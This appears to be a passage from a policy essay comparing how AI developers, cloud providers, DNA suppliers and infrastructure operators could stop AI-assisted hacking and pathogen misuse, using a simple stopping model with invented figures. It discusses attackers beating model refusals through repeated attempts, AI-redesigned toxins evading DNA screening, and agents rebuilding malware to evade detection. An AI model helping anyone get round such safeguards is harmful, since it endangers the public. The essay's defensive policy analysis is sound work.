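The evidence about this threat is weaker than the evidence about hacking. The AI Security Institute can let a model attack a simulated company from start to finish, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a pathogen. Researchers have to study separate steps and estimate how much the model would help overall.

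### How much one company can stop

A simple model helps to compare the companies:

share stopped = coverage × detection × timeliness

Coverage is the share of all attempts that use the company's service. Detection is the share of those attempts that the company recognises as dangerous. Timeliness is the share of recognised attempts that it stops before they do serious harm.

Suppose people make 100 attempts at an attack, and 70 of them use one developer's hosted model. If the developer recognises 80 percent of those, it finds 56. If it acts in time on 90 percent of the attempts it finds, it stops about 50. The table uses invented figures to compare this developer with a cloud provider.

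| Company | Coverage | Detection | Timeliness | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% |
| The same developer, after many attackers move to open models | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Cloud provider | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |

The move to open models cuts the developer's success at stopping misuse by more than half, even though its filters work as well as before. By contrast, nearly every attacker rents something from the cloud provider, but the provider rarely knows what they are doing.

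Real detection rates are hard to find. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who made 20 would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. The developer can prevent this by investigating accounts with repeated refusals, so it needs to monitor users as well as train the model to refuse.

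The developer and the cloud provider can stop more attempts together than either can alone. If their failures are independent, the cloud provider stops 9 percent of the attempts that the developer misses, and the total rises to 55 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.09) = 0.549

Their failures may not be independent, however. A skilled attacker with a convincing false identity and a stolen access key could fool both companies. If the cloud provider stopped only attempts that the developer would have stopped anyway, the two together would still stop 50 percent. Or the cloud provider may be good at finding people the developer misses, such as those who run an open-weight model on rented machines. If it stopped only attempts that the developer missed, the two together would stop 59 percent.

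The model also gives every attempt equal weight, though a government's hackers might make only one attempt in a hundred and be far more dangerous than the other 99. When a single success could kill thousands of people, 55 percent is a poor result, which is a strong reason to have several companies that can each stop an attempt.

### Developers see the request

Developers of hosted models do well on two of Kraakman's conditions for a useful gatekeeper. The misconduct is serious and hard to deter, since a foreign military hacker may never face a court and someone willing to start a pandemic may not care about prison. Developers can also detect misuse at relatively low cost, because they already run automated filters on their customers' prompts. No other company can so easily see a user ask for help with an attack and refuse before anything has happened.

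A fast response matters more against hacking than against biological misuse. A ban often comes too late to stop an intrusion that takes hours. Making a pathogen takes much longer, so a developer that misses the first suspicious question may still have time to ban the user and warn the authorities.

The main objection to relying on developers is that they earn money from the people they are supposed to police. A filter that blocks a harmless request annoys a paying customer, who may switch to a more lenient rival. In September, Dario Amodei acknowledged the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse. Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

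Karpf is right that the public should not have to take a developer's word about safety, especially since counts of banned accounts don't show how many misusers went undetected. But this is a better argument for outside inspection than for making someone else responsible for stopping misuse. Only developers can train a model to refuse, and a government inspector would need much the same filters to check millions of prompts an hour.

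Kraakman's reliability condition requires that a gatekeeper be able to stop wrongdoers even when they have alternatives. Developers do worse on this condition because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Their refusals mainly delay a determined attacker, giving other companies time to fix software flaws or improve DNA screening.

### Clouds that know their customers

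Cloud providers could catch some of the people who leave hosted models, because most would have to rent a cluster of chips to run a large open-weight model. The law could require a provider to establish who a customer is before renting out that much computing, as a bank does before opening an account. If a newly registered company asked for a cluster, the provider would check who owned the company and whether its stated business was real. It could then refuse or report the customer, or stop a banned customer from returning under a new name.

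Identity checks wouldn't reveal what the customer was doing. A real biotechnology company with a dishonest employee would pass them. In the invented example, even if the checks doubled the cloud provider's detection rate to 0.4, the provider would stop only 18 percent of attempts. After another company noticed an attack, the checks would still help investigators connect the rented machines to a person.

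The size of purchase that triggers a check also matters. A rule meant to catch companies training new models might apply only to customers who rent thousands of chips. It could miss an attacker, who can run a compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 18. A lower threshold would catch more attackers, but it would also cover university departments and small businesses.

The usual objection to identity checks on people who rent computers is privacy. A journalist in an authoritarian country may have good reasons to rent anonymously, and a database of everyone who rents powerful chips would tempt thieves and governments. But an identity check at the time of purchase is much less intrusive than reading the customer's files. Checking only customers who rent large clusters, and deleting their identity documents after verification, would protect most people who need anonymity.

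A more serious weakness is that customers refused by an American cloud provider may find a foreign one that asks fewer questions, or buy their own chips. Meeting Kraakman's reliability condition therefore requires similar rules in several countries. Cloud providers also have little commercial reason to turn away a large customer who pays on time, so they are unlikely to adopt strict checks unless the law requires them.

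American law has moved slowly on this. Sanctions already forbid cloud providers from serving people on government blacklists. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed also making providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by early 2026. The proposal was aimed at foreign customers, so it would have done little to stop an American extremist.

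### DNA companies that screen orders

A DNA company can stop a dangerous order without knowing whether AI was involved. Its software compares the sequence a customer submits with sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a close match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA. A stranger with a home address probably can't justify such an order the way a vaccine laboratory can.

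Screening by DNA companies doesn't weaken when a new open-weight model appears, because the attacker still needs the physical material. Detection is fairly cheap and happens before anyone can use the product. Success depends mainly on how many companies screen, because DNA companies, unlike pharmacists who stock morphine, are not all obliged to refuse a suspicious buyer.

A group of large DNA companies has voluntarily screened orders since 2009. These companies pay for software and staff and lose some sales, so less careful competitors can deliver faster and charge less. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested had filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but the result suggests that many companies were not checking orders carefully enough.

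AI may also make screening harder. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past some screening software, then worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most of them. DNA companies will need to keep updating their software as biological design tools improve. Even perfect screening would not stop someone who already had a dangerous organism, or a government that made its own DNA.

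Governments have mostly encouraged screening without requiring it:

- In the United States, a 2024 White House framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. Privately funded buyers could go elsewhere. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and officials missed the 90-day deadline.
- Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would make screening compulsory for American suppliers.
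- The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024.
- The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

The case for a legal duty is stronger here than for cloud providers. The check is narrower, it intrudes less on privacy, and most customers already work for institutions that can vouch for them. A law would also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by not screening.

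### Defenders of the targeted system

The operator of a water or power network is positioned to encounter every attack on that network, whichever model, cloud provider or payment method the attacker used. Gatekeepers lack this coverage. The operator isn't a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because it doesn't sell the attacker a service.

Operators can also do much to prevent catastrophic misuse with familiar security measures. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes their falling cost largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to hosted models. These attackers exploited no new weaknesses. A company that installs fixes promptly, removes unused accounts and keeps its office computers separate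 from its pumps will be much harder to attack.

Many operators don't do this well. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gained broad control of two infrastructure organisations' networks. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to show how common the problem is, but unlike the AI Security Institute's test, CISA's involved people attacking real networks with staff on duty.

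AI should help defenders find flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. However, a water company still has to install each fix, and may first have to test it or stop a pump. An attacker can use the published fix to work out where the flaw was.

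Defenders also have to be more careful with AI agents than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake may lose a few dollars and try again, but a mistake by the water company's own agent could shut off the supply it was meant to protect. Attackers' agents can also adapt quickly. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever a security product recognised it. Software that looks only for known malware will be less useful against such a group.

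Cost is the main objection to relying on operators. A small town's water company may have one person in charge of all its computers. It also bears only part of the loss if homes and hospitals have no water, so its private incentive to invest in security is too weak. Technology companies can cover some of the expense. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, has invited infrastructure operators to apply for free AI scans (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*). But a scan only lists problems, which somebody still has to fix. Governments should set minimum standards for operators and help pay for the ones that can't afford to meet them.

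### All the positions compared

The table rates each position by what it could realistically do about the two threats.

| Position | Attack on infrastructure | Dangerous pathogen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Strong | Strong against novices | Users can move to open models |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Strong only before release | Strong only before release | Cannot recall copies |
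| Cloud provider | Moderate | Weak | Rarely knows what customers are doing |
| Honest deployer | Strong against stolen keys and rogue staff | Strong against rogue staff | No help if the deployer is the attacker |
| App platform | Weak | Weak | Attackers seldom need it |
| Payment network | Weak | Weak | Dangerous purchases look ordinary |
| DNA company | None | Strong if all companies screen | Some suppliers may not |
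| Operator of the targeted system | Strong | None | Cost and slow repairs |

Payment networks are poorly placed to stop either threat. They succeeded against shops that sold counterfeit goods because those shops needed thousands of strangers to pay by card, which neither threat requires. Payment networks could still help investigators identify who paid for a suspicious cloud account or DNA order.

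Sharing warnings would improve most of these ratings. If a developer banned someone for trying to make a pathogen, a DNA company would want to know before shipping that person an order. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Chinese companies and Western researchers, recommends sharing evidence of risks and dividing responsibilities by how much control each party actually has. Yet fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

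Shared warnings would also give companies more power over people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher whose questions about viruses triggered a developer's filter might lose access to AI models, cloud computing and DNA suppliers at once, without learning why. Law professor Rory Van Loo describes a similar danger in *The New Gatekeepers*. Regulators with few resources can benefit from making companies inspect and punish others, but a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Companies should therefore share names only for a short list of grave threats, record the evidence, and let people appeal to someone outside the company. Police could delay telling a suspect about the warning when disclosure might endanger lives.

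### What the proposed laws would change

Lawmakers have concentrated on model developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that several state bills and foreign rules contain the same duties, including written safety plans, public disclosure and risk assessments. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of advanced models. It came from their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the government's existing powers provide no due process for affected companies and that Congress should fix this soon.

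Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the labs. Governments could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the wait as a speed limit, meant to keep AI from taking over its own development.

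Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company would be shaping regulation to suit itself. Sacks had already said in September that safety was up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline developers. Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker.

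Sacks has a point about competition. Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new company can, and a compulsory wait might help today's leaders stay ahead. The size limits in Anthropic's June plan would spare most small developers, but not a well-funded challenger. Congress could reduce that danger by having an independent agency set the tests and by publishing the criteria.

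Liability is a poor substitute for testing when the harm could be catastrophic. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never discover which model had helped cause it. A court judgment would also come too late for the people killed. Outside testing before release has a better chance of preventing an attack.

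But Amodei's five proposals all concern developers. He writes that whether someone can misuse AI for a cyberattack or biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". It also depends on whether the water company has fixed its software and whether a DNA company checks the order. Better testing might improve a developer's detection, but it would not bring back attackers who have moved to open models. If that left the developer with coverage of 0.3, even perfect detection and timing would stop only 30 percent of attempts.
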